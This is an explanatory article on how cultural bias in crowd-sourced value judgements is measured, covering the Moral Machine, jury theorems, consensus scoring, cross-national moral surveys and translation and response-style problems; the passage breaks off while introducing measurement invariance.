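# Cultural bias in crowd-sourced value judgements: how it is measured and what corrections achieve

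## What a crowd's value judgement is and when a difference counts as bias

A crowd-sourced value judgement is a verdict reached by combining many people's answers to a question of value, such as whether an act is wrong or a text is offensive. The people may be website volunteers, paid raters, survey respondents or members of an expert panel. Test designers use these verdicts as answer keys, AI developers use them to decide which outputs count as unsafe, and some researchers have proposed them as a guide for machines that face moral choices. People from different cultures often answer such questions differently, so the verdict depends partly on whom the organisers asked and how they combined the answers. Critics who call such a verdict culturally biased can mean several different things.

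### From question to verdict

Getting a crowd's judgement requires choosing a question, recruiting judges, collecting their answers on some scale and combining the answers into one. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, asked which of two groups of characters a car with failed brakes should sacrifice. The judges were whoever came to the site. Each session presented 13 such dilemmas, and the scale had two points, one for each outcome. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people. It estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of a dilemma, then averaged the weights over everybody. A car could use the averaged weights to score any two options and choose the one with the higher score.

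Every step can skew the result. A choice between two outcomes shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. Visitors to a website are not a random sample of humanity, which matters if the target population (the people whose judgements the crowd should represent) is all of humanity. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* divides the process similarly, into criteria, origin, measurement and aggregation. It adds legitimacy because a method can gather many people's values and still lack democratic authority.

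A cultural group is a set of people whom researchers treat as sharing a culture, usually because they come from the same country. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied safety datasets, which are collections of texts, images or conversations that people have rated for harm. These datasets did not record which culture raters identify with, so they used geography instead. They preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence, because recent immigrants may not yet have adopted local values. They trusted nationality less than country of birth, because raters with two passports may report whichever nationality earns them more on crowd-work sites.

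In a hypothetical panel, 100 people judge whether an act is wrong, 80 from culture A and 20 from culture B. Twenty of the judges from A and 18 of those from B call it wrong. The pooled verdict, the single answer from combining all judges regardless of group, is "acceptable", because only 38 of the 100 call the act wrong.

A group's deviation rate is the share of its judgements that differ from a stated reference verdict. The reference must be stated every time because B's judges deviate heavily from the pooled verdict but hardly at all from their own majority. The deviation gap is the difference between two groups' rates against the same reference. A correction can shrink the gap by erasing a minority's dissent, so it also matters how much of that dissent remains visible in the output. Minority retention is a working name for this amount, not an established statistic.

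### Estimating a weight and judging an act

Much of the trust in crowds comes from a different kind of question, one whose answer can be measured. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox, which is its weight after butchering. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.8 per cent.

The mathematical counterpart is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that jurors choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each juror independently has a better than even chance of picking it. Then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) calculates that if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.753 among 11 voters, 0.926 among 51 and 0.979 among 101. But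 if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. Similarly, for averages, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the condition that individual estimates must be correct in expectation, so adding people does not remove a systematic error that everybody shares.

All of this assumes a correct answer that exists independently of the voting. Philosophers dispute whether questions of value have one, and nobody can directly measure how wrong an act is. Even the crowd's collective choice can be unknown. Noothigattu's team could not repeat on the Moral Machine data one of the accuracy tests they had run on synthetic data, because they did not know which option the 1.3 million voters would have chosen collectively. A larger and better-sampled crowd gives a more precise estimate of what the target population believes. Whether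 that estimate is also closer to the moral truth depends on assumptions that nobody can test from the crowd's answers.

### Four things people mean by cultural bias

The simplest complaint is exclusion, meaning that the organisers never asked people from some cultures. An analyst can detect this by comparing the list of judges with the target population, but often no such list exists. Saakyan et al. found 1,062 candidate records in their search, but only 8 datasets reported both the raters' demographics and their geographic or cultural background. In one of the eight, 97 per cent of raters belonged to a single cultural zone, which is a group of countries with similar values in international surveys.

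Even if the organisers asked everyone, people may have understood the question differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) gives the example of warriors and pacifists, who may both value courage but apply the word to very different deeds. If a panel included both, their disagreement about courage would partly be about what the word means. Some cases are harder to classify because, as Wong (1998) notes in *Descriptive relativism*, societies may need to implement the same values differently under different conditions. Researchers can look for misunderstanding by asking judges what they took the question to mean and by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a question or scale works the same way in each group.

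A third complaint is that dissent gets lost. B's judges took part and understood the question, but the combining rule left no trace of their view in the result. In the imaginary panel, most of B calls the act wrong, but the output is only the word "acceptable". Anyone who has the individual answers can see this by computing each group's verdict separately. The problem is not limited to majority voting. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed the averaging of weights that Noothigattu's team had proposed, using a simplified population of two groups whose members all agree with one another. Among the cases on which the two groups disagree, the minority prevails in a smaller share than its share of the population, even when everyone reports honestly. The shortfall grows as the groups' values move further apart. Feffer and his colleagues argue that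 the problem remains when members of a group differ, as they do in real populations.

Finally, a group's judgement may be morally mistaken, which no tally of answers can show. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that in practice a designer can align machines only with some set of beliefs about value, never with value itself. A dataset of judgements has the same limit. If every judge in A and B agreed, the deviation would vanish, but the shared judgement might still be wrong. The sincere testimony of the people most affected does not settle the question either, because people who have lived with deprivation may come to expect no better, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A survey can show that a group relies on a false belief about the facts or contradicts its own principles, but drawing a conclusion about the act from this still takes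 a moral argument.

### What a deviation means to a relativist, a universalist and a proceduralist

Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines metaethical relativism as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. Such relativists usually hold that a moral judgement can be true relative to one group's standards and false relative to another's, so two societies with different moral frameworks can disagree without either being mistaken. On this view, B's deviation is evidence that two moral codes differ, and the pooled verdict is suspect because it may not be true relative to any code. Relativists also differ on whose code applies: appraiser relativists use the standards of the person judging, while agent relativists use those of the person judged. If the act were a custom of B's own, an agent relativist could say that the 80 judges from A were the wrong people to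 ask.

Even under relativism, a group can be wrong about its own values. A relativist can say that what is true for a society is whatever its fundamental standards imply, and most of its members may misread those standards. Defining the group is harder. People belong at once to a nation, a religion and an ethnicity whose values may conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism finds no objective way to divide the world into the relevant groups. The two of B's 20 judges who side with A's majority deviate from their culture if judges are grouped by country of birth, but they might be typical of another culture if judges are grouped by religion.

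Universalists, more often called objectivists in philosophy, hold that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes moral realists as going further and taking moral truths to be independent of human practices and thinking. For a universalist, if the two groups have not misunderstood each other, then most of A's judges or most of B's are wrong, but we cannot tell which from the counts. Objectivists expect to trace the error to a mistake of fact or logic, or to prejudice, ideology or self-interest. Relativists answer that this will not work for every dispute. Wong's examples of disputes that resist explanation by differing circumstances are whether it is right to eat animals, what moral status a foetus has, and whether one innocent person may be sacrificed for a hundred others.

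Even if the universalist is right, A's greater numbers are weak evidence that its judgement is correct. The jury theorem in its original form requires independent jurors, and the entry on jury theorems lists shared language, concepts and evidence among the common causes that lead voters to make the same mistakes. People raised in the same culture have many of these in common, so 80 of them can't be counted as 80 independent jurors. The same applies to a group of 20.

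Someone who wants only a fair procedure can set that dispute aside. List and Goodin describe procedural democrats, who hold that an outcome is right solely because it was reached in the correct way. Nearly all of them accept majority rule when there are only two options. On this view, "acceptable" stands, and B's judges have lost a vote, which does not in itself wrong them. They would have a grievance if B were due more than 20 seats, or if nobody had listened to them.

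Gabriel prefers this approach for a reason he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not persuade the rest with evidence and argument alone. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on them. Gabriel instead looks for principles that people could endorse for their own different reasons, would choose without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs, or could reach by adding up individual views fairly. These three methods may support different principles. For example, a person who did not know whether she belonged to A or B might well refuse a rule that lets A's majority judge B's customs. Gabriel does not rely on procedure alone, since he allows that designers may have to build in constraints against oppressive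 practices that have wide support.

Researchers dispute whether crowd-sourcing can deliver fairness in this sense. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that where reasonable people disagree, crowd-sourcing provides neither enough reason to believe the verdict nor enough political legitimacy to act on it. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* contains a related argument, that adding up people's views cannot avoid deep normative commitments. That seems right at least about the set-up. Somebody had to decide to give A 80 of the panel's seats and B 20, and the panel's own vote cannot justify that decision.

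Judges may be as divided as philosophers over whether moral judgements are true for everyone. Experimenters have described moral disagreements to people and asked whether at most one side could be correct. Many say yes, but a significant number say no. People are more likely to say yes about robbery than about abortion, and more likely to say yes when the two sides share a culture. Some judges on a panel may therefore be reporting what they believe is true for everyone, while others may be reporting the rule of their own society.

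### Consensus-based assessment

In consensus-based assessment, examiners mark each person against the crowd's answer. Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, recommend it for fields that lack recognised experts and settled knowledge. Each test-taker reads a scenario and rates several possible responses. In the simplest version, the examiner computes the mean rating of each response over everyone who took the test, then averages the absolute differences between a person's ratings and those means. A smaller average difference gives a better score.

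The rationale is that beginners' errors scatter in different directions while experts' answers cluster. If the two groups' answers share the same centre and differ only in spread, the mean of many beginners' answers will be close to the experts' answer. Legree and colleagues report substantial agreement between the two kinds of key on tests that allowed the comparison. They also argue that, before Noah Webster's dictionary, an examiner testing the vocabulary of American colonists would have done better to poll colonists than English professors at Oxford and Cambridge, who were unlikely to welcome American innovations. This is a good argument against using a foreign key, and it works equally well against a key that one culture's majority sets for another culture.

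The method depends on everyone's judgements sharing one centre. Where two cultures have different centres, a person's distance from the pooled mean reflects which culture they come from but is scored as a lack of skill. Legree and his co-authors accept that groups can understand an item very differently, such as whether the United States should have invaded Iraq. They treat such items as occasional, and as a reason to study the disagreement while keeping the method.

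Distance from the mean is a fair measure of error when the question is what a population thinks. In the study *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people and six language models estimated American social norms in 555 everyday scenarios. Average American opinion can be measured, so a person who estimates it wrongly has made a mistake. Someone giving their own moral judgement does not make that mistake by differing from the average.

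In *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, Barchard and Russell (2006) worked out how the penalty on smaller groups arises. They concentrated on two scoring rules that had performed best when MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) compared five in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*. Suppose people are shown a picture of a face with four emotion words, and 5, 60, 20 and 15 per cent choose each word. Mode scoring gives 1 point for the most popular word and 0 for any other. Proportion scoring gives each word the proportion of people who chose it, so the most popular scores 0.60 and the next 0.20.

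Under mode scoring, a group's average on an item is the share of its members who chose the keyed answer, so it is highest when the key is the group's own most common answer. In a pooled sample, the key is usually the larger group's most common answer. If the smaller group's most common answer is different, its average can be lower than it would be under its own key, but never higher, while the larger group's average is unchanged. In the imaginary panel, nearly all of B's judges would score zero for giving an answer that is normal in B.

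Proportion scoring avoids the penalty in many cases. In an example from Barchard and Russell, a group scores 0.344 under its own key and 0.35 under the key of another group whose most popular answer is different. But when the members of each group agree among themselves and the two groups disagree, members of the larger group necessarily score higher. Barchard and Russell thought this extreme was unlikely on most ability tests and more plausible on tests of values, beliefs and interests. Cultures A and B are fairly close to this extreme.

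Scoring each group against its own key would remove the penalty, but this assumes that all groups are equally knowledgeable, which may be false on an ability test. A key written by experts might not remove the penalty, because if the experts disagree along the same group lines as everyone else, the group with fewer experts will get the low scores.

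## How moral judgements differ between countries in surveys and dilemmas

Scoring people against the majority's answers penalises a smaller cultural group more when the groups' moral judgements differ more. Researchers have measured these differences with representative surveys, open online experiments, vignettes and paired comparisons. These methods reach different people and don't all show the same amount of disagreement between cultures.

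### Who answers and what the answers can show

A representative survey draws its respondents at random from a country's whole adult population, so it is the best way to estimate what share of a country holds a view. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used such surveys to ask people in 25 countries whether behaviours such as drinking alcohol, gambling and having an affair are morally wrong. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Cooperman, 2026) reports that Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through an online panel in Australia. Most of the face-to-face countries are poorer than the telephone countries, so an effect of talking to an interviewer in person could be mistaken for a cultural difference. These surveys also have room for only a few short questions, so they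 do not establish, for example, whether someone who calls gambling wrong would include buying a weekly lottery ticket.

An open online experiment can collect enough answers to test thousands of variations on a case and show how changing a detail changes the judgement. But because participants choose to take part, it cannot show what share of a country would agree with that judgement.

Vignettes are short stories in which the researcher changes one detail at a time, such as whether a man took someone else's bag on purpose. Teams in several countries give the same translated stories to groups they try to keep similar, often university students, so that differences between countries are less likely to reflect age or schooling. But students from different countries may be too similar, in which case comparing them will tend to understate how much their countries differ. Hedrih (2026), in *Why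 relying on university students skews global psychological research*, reports on a study of 95 countries in which higher education, but not wealth, was associated with being culturally closer to Western nations.

In a paired comparison, respondents choose the better of two options. They don't have to interpret a rating such as "4 out of 6", which removes one source of misunderstanding between cultures. Their answers rank the options but don't show how good or bad each one is, since someone who finds both terrible must still pick one.

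### Forty million choices about a car

The Moral Machine is an open online experiment that uses paired comparisons. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million choices by people in 233 countries and territories, more than twice as many choices as Noothigattu's team used for its voting system. Each dilemma drew on 20 kinds of character, including a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a male executive and a dog. A full session contained two dilemmas on each of six contrasts (people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status) and one wholly random dilemma. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether its passengers were at risk and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues counted about 26 million possible dilemmas, excluding the wholly random ones.

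Because the software varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately. For age, they subtracted the probability that respondents spared older characters from the probability that they spared younger ones, averaging over everything else in the scene. The difference was 0.49, so about three choices in four favoured the young. The preferences for sparing people over animals and more lives over fewer were also strong, while those for sparing women and pedestrians were weak. In contrast, the experts on Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction based on personal features, including age, in 2017.

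About 490,000 respondents also filled in a survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these factors reversed any of the nine preferences, and each shifted them by less than 0.1. MIT News reports more pronounced variation between groups of countries. Awad and colleagues scored each of 130 countries on the nine preferences and used an algorithm to merge the most similar countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one.

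These clusters deserve to be taken seriously because they roughly match the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to representative values surveys. The match matters because an algorithm of this kind will find clusters in any data. The worldwide averages deserve less trust because the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. In an unweighted pool, the largest national sample therefore counts more than 4,000 times as much as the smallest.

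### The same order at different levels

The website also offered three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, but the one worker's body will stop the trolley. In Footbridge, the man can push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people. In all 42 countries, support for the sacrifice was highest in Switch, lower in Loop and lowest in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81, 72 and 51 per cent respectively.

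The researchers took this shared order as a sign of basic cognitive processes that people everywhere share. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offered no evidence for that inference. Despite the shared order, countries varied a good deal in how many people endorsed each sacrifice, and the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied most. Support for pushing the man in Footbridge averaged 51 per cent, so the majority almost certainly favoured it in some countries and opposed it in others. A pooled verdict on Footbridge would therefore depend on which countries most visitors came from. It would also depend on who those visitors were, since about a third of the sample were young, college-educated men.

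The choice of countries also affects how large the difference between East and West appears. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in the East, so the many studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the difference. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships, was a better predictor than the division between East and West. Across the 23 countries with data, its correlation with endorsing the sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. Their explanation is that people distrust those who would sacrifice someone, and a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. They allow that this pressure might change what people believe or only what they are willing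 to admit. If it changes only what they admit, part of the measured difference in values would be a difference in candour.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a finding from American experiments holds in other countries. In those experiments, people judged a sacrifice more harshly if the agent had to use his own physical force, and especially if he also intended the victim's death as the means of saving the others. The new study covered 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. On a nine-point scale of acceptability, personal force lowered the average rating of the trolley sacrifice by 0.85 points in the East, 1.10 in the South and 0.59 in the West. The extra effect of combining force with intention was clear in the West. In the South, the evidence for it was strong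 only when the team included people who already knew the trolley problem, and in the East it was inconclusive even then. The team also expected both effects to be stronger in collectivist cultures, but found no strong association.

These figures come from a small part of the sample, because exclusion rules the team had set in advance removed 80.6 per cent of participants from the main analysis, most often because they had met such dilemmas before. Exclusions also differed by region. In one trolley experiment, 18.6 per cent of Eastern and 17.7 per cent of Southern participants failed the attention check, compared with 7.2 per cent of Western participants. The effect of personal force remained when the team included participants who had met such dilemmas before.

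People might agree more about ordinary conduct than about rare dilemmas such as runaway trolleys. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in ten situations, such as kissing in a job interview or laughing out loud in a library. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Societies again ranked the combinations in a similar order, and the paper describes the variation between them as relatively small.

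The differences that did appear between societies were related to individualistic morality, meaning how far people put fairness, liberty and preventing harm ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. The team's scores for this ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional point was associated with ratings 0.28 higher on the six-step scale, so the predicted difference between those two countries is about 0.9 of a step. The more individualistic societies were relatively lenient about vulgar behaviour but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, a difference that a single score for how strict a culture is would miss.

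Slightly more than half of the participants in the everyday-norms survey were students. This mattered less than Hedrih's article would suggest, since students and non-students barely differed in individualistic morality, and the survey's national averages on related values correlated at 0.72 and 0.81 with those from representative samples. Missing questions are a more awkward problem. To satisfy local ethics committees, the researchers dropped the items on kissing in Saudi Arabia and on kissing and flirting in Kuwait. The two societies would probably stand out on these behaviours, so the survey may understate the variation between countries.

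*Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* in which students from 41 cultural groups sorted 30 people, animals and other entities into four rings by how much moral concern they deserve. In nearly every group, family and friends came at the top and violent criminals at the bottom. The groups disagreed more about foreign citizens and political opponents, whom only 21 of the 41 placed above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Combining the groups into one ranking would put one side above the other and hide this nearly even split.

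The 41 groups are probably the same as those in a dataset from 2018 and 2019 that *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* also used. That dataset covers 6,665 students at 41 universities in 35 countries, so each "culture" is the students of a single university. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland count as four groups and Nigeria as one, so counting groups gives the United Kingdom four times Nigeria's weight.

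### Differences that depend on the story

Vignette studies suggest that cultures differ in how much they excuse unintended harm, not just in overall harshness, so adding a constant to one culture's ratings would not correct for the difference. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, re-examined a study that Barrett and others had run in ten societies. Participants judged stories about theft, a punch in a crowded market, a poisoned water supply and forbidden food, in which the culprit acted either on purpose or by accident or mistake. In Los Angeles, people treated an honest mistake as an almost complete excuse for the theft, the punch and the poisoning. People in most of the other societies did not, and in some they judged a man who unknowingly poisoned the water to be nearly as bad as one who did it knowingly.

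Barrett and Saxe argue against concluding that some cultures ignore intentions when they assign blame. Societies differed only modestly in how much intention mattered overall, while differences in how they judged particular stories accounted for about twice as much of the variation. Every society also accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence. Barrett and Saxe give a similar example from Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings catastrophe on everyone whether or not the couple knew they were related, but distinguish carefully between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and on purpose. A deviation measured on one set of stories may therefore be a poor guide to how the same group will judge another set.

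### Nicaragua and Papua

Online studies reach only people who can read a national language and have access to a computer. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) took trolley problems to a village of about 350 indigenous Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. A local assistant read each story aloud and showed a picture. Of those who heard each version, 93.5 per cent said they would pull the lever and 78.1 per cent said they would push the man. Both figures are higher than in any of the 42 countries in the online study. In a version with stampeding cattle instead of a trolley, 62.1 per cent said they would push the man. Only Vietnam's figure for the footbridge dilemma was higher, and only slightly.

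Only about 30 people answered each version, and their answers were not very stable. Among 47 villagers who took part in two rounds, usually at least a week apart, the share who declined to act rose from 8.5 to 27.7 per cent. But a second study with all 120 available adults supports the main result. In every scenario, at least 60 per cent rated the sacrifice as good or very good. Many volunteered reasons, most often that one death is better than five. Some considered people outside the story. One pointed out that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community, and another that the Mayangna are few in number.

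Winking and Koster describe an earlier study by Sorokowski and colleagues in which the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five, and did so less often than any other population on record. The researchers attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge, which is common among the Yali. If that is right, many Yali refused because of the consequences of killing, although a psychologist would normally code their answer as obedience to a rule against it.

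These two communities show that the 42 countries do not cover the full range of human moral judgements. Two communities are too few to show what small-scale societies are like in general, especially when they differ this much from each other. Neither would noticeably change a pooled verdict, even if every adult in it took part.

### Weighing illnesses against each other

Cross-national surveys are also used to settle questions outside moral psychology. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury. To add up such different conditions, its researchers give each one a disability weight from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). Early editions took the weights from small panels of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the public instead, as reported in *Common values in assessing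 health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in their households, face to face in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. Another 16,328 people answered on an open website.

The respondents read descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. From these choices the researchers estimated a scale for 220 health states. To fix the scale's position between 0 and 1, they asked only the web respondents further questions that compared the benefits of health programmes. The results of each survey correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

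This is high agreement for such different countries, though the correlations overstate it slightly. Each survey's answers are part of the pool, so each correlation partly compares a survey with itself. A correlation also reflects the order and spacing of the conditions but not their overall level, which came from self-selected web users. The question itself may explain some of the agreement, since people who would disagree about whose life to save can still agree that a person with severe multiple sclerosis is less healthy than one with mild hearing loss.

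### Variation within and between countries

In a survey about AI in 29 countries, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and the rest was among people in the same country. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports this result using data from the International Social Survey Programme, in which national institutes ask the same questions. Around 42,000 adults said how worried they were that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or being operated on by a robot.

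In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) analysed how people value nature and other human beings, using data from 7,443 students and 640,178 respondents to representative surveys. National characteristics explained 5 to 7 per cent of the variance in the moral worth people assigned. If this refers only to measured characteristics, such as a country's level of development, then all differences between countries together would explain at least as much.

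Country can account for a small share of the variation in moral judgements even when the majorities in two countries disagree. Suppose two countries are the same size, and 62 per cent of people in one call an act wrong, compared with 38 per cent in the other. If "wrong" is scored as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.12 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.12² = 0.0144, or 5.8 per cent of the total. By the same calculation, culture accounts for 29 per cent of the variance in the imaginary panel of cultures A and B, so those two are much more divided than countries typically are in these surveys.

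On the job question, about 60 per cent of people were worried on average, but the figure was roughly 43 per cent in Finland and 82 per cent in the Philippines. This spread is about what a country share of 6 per cent of the variance implies. Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which works with the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale statisticians conventionally set the variance within countries at π²/3, or about 3.29. A 6 per cent share then means a variance of about 0.21 between countries. Around an average of 60 per cent, 95 per cent of countries should fall between about 38 and 79 per cent, and almost one in five should fall below half. Some of the spread may be due to timing, because the fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, while AI was changing quickly.

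The share of variance within countries also includes noise. When a villager in Nicaragua gives different answers in two rounds, the difference counts as variation within the village, although it may not reflect lasting disagreement. Such noise largely cancels out in a national average. With a country share of 6 per cent and random samples of 1,000 people per country, about 98 per cent of the variance in the national averages would come from real differences between countries and the rest from sampling error.

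A person's country is therefore a poor guide to their answer, but the mix of countries in a crowd can still decide its verdict. In a crowd of only Finns and Filipinos who answer as their compatriots did, most people are worried about jobs once Filipinos make up more than 18 per cent, so recruiting 20 per cent Filipinos instead of 15 would reverse the verdict.

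## Whether people in different cultures are answering the same question

Combining survey answers from Finland and the Philippines about how worried people are assumes that "worried" means much the same in both countries. People can give different answers because a translator changed the question, because a word covers different things where they live, because they use rating scales differently, or because they compare themselves with different people. Researchers have tests and corrections for all of these, but the corrections can't always separate differences in reporting from real disagreement, so they may remove some of both.

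### How answers can differ when values do not

Translators often have to choose between a literal equivalent and a familiar one. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, 2023) changed "gang member" to "hooligan" when they ran an American experiment on moral dilemmas in Britain. If British students saved fewer hooligans than Americans saved gang members, they might simply have pictured a different kind of person. Some statements barely translate. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, 2023) recall that researchers working in Iran had difficulty with "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural".

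Even a correctly translated question can bring different things to mind in different cultures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* describes research in Ghana, where people were much more likely than Americans to believe that their friends were plotting against them. A Ghanaian asked what people owe their friends may be thinking of a riskier relationship than an American would.

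Psychologists use the term "response styles" for people's habits in using rating scales. One is agreeing with whatever the survey proposes. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that people in some cultures tend to agree with more statements, even contradictory ones. Another response style is preferring the ends of the scale or the middle. Suppose one judge finds a joke offensive and rates its offensiveness 7 out of 7, while another is just as sure that it is harmless but avoids extremes and rates it 3. Their average is 5, which is on the offensive side of the midpoint, 4.

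The reference-group effect arises when people judge themselves against those around them. An American asked how much she values her family may compare herself with other Americans and decide that she values hers more than they do. If everyone made this comparison accurately, the average person in every country would answer "about average", and a survey would find no difference between countries, however much their values differed.

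### Warmth and duty in 100 cultures

In a collectivist culture, people put relationships and duties to their group ahead of personal wishes, and in an individualist culture they do the opposite. When psychologists introduced questionnaires on collectivism in the 1990s, scholars of East Asia expected people there to score higher than Westerners. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in an analysis of 76 studies, the questionnaires were no better than a coin flip at detecting this difference. One meta-analysis found Japan less collectivist than the United States. Some researchers concluded that Japanese collectivism was a stereotype, and many others that self-report surveys were unsuitable for comparing cultures.

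Thomas Talhelm, a psychologist at Arizona State University, blamed the older questionnaires because they mixed two ideas, according to ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, a press release about his 2026 study. Some statements were about warm feelings towards people in general, such as "to me, pleasure is spending time with others", and others were about duties in close relationships, such as caring for ageing parents at home.

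*Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) gives the study's figures for two statements of the first kind, rated from 1 to 7. For "Winning is everything", Chinese participants averaged 3.5 and Americans 2.3. For "My relationships with others are more important than my own accomplishments", Chinese participants averaged 3.7 and Americans 4.6. Cultural psychologists had overwhelmingly predicted the reverse for both statements.

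Talhelm's team then wrote a scale solely about concrete duties in close relationships, which they call responsibilism, and gave it to 12,247 people in 100 countries. Scores were highest in Africa and South Asia, lower in East, Southeast and Central Asia, and lowest in North America, Europe and Australia. East Asia scored well above North America on these statements about duty, even though Americans look more collectivist than the Chinese on the statements about warmth. If a questionnaire averages the two kinds of statement, countries that differ on both can end up with the same score.

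Response styles do not explain the two averages Rutar gives well. A habit of agreeing would have raised both Chinese averages, but one was higher than the American average and the other lower. A habit of choosing the middle could have pulled the Chinese average for "Winning is everything" up towards the midpoint of 4, but it could not have put the Chinese average for relationships below 4 when the American average was above it. The reference-group effect is harder to exclude, because Americans might think their compatriots more competitive than they are. Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is evidence for both effects but consider the confusion of concepts more fundamental. The duty scale supports their view, because it is also a self-report survey and it did find large differences.

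Judging a collectivism scale by whether it puts East Asia above the West is somewhat circular, since a survey ought to test that ranking. Behaviour is better evidence. Scores on the duty scale predicted better than the older scales how many people live alone, whether people give blood to family or to strangers, and whether they expect a friend to lie for them in court. But these all involve obligations to close relations, so they support the claim that the scale measures duty and leave open whether "collectivism" should mean duty. In a sceptical commentary, *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, Downes (2026) objects to the study's "loaded terminology", and the team's name for the other kind of collectivism, "warm fuzzy", is not neutral.

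The best-known country scores for individualism, which go back to Geert Hofstede's work in 1980, have faced similar doubts. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that the consultancy associated with his framework updated the scores in 2023, partly because the data were old and unrepresentative and partly because of doubts about whether the questions covered individualism.

### Back-translation and measurement invariance

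In back-translation, one translator puts the questionnaire into the new language and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Researchers compare the result with the original and fix what has changed. This catches mistakes in wording but not the problem with friends in Ghana, since both translators could render "friend" correctly. It can also remove a real difference between cultures, because researchers may drop a statement that does not translate back accurately, and the reason may be that one culture has a moral idea the other lacks.

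Tests of measurement invariance look for trouble in the answers themselves. They need several statements about the same trait, such as loyalty. The researchers model each person's answer to each statement as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Researchers then check three increasingly strict levels of invariance.

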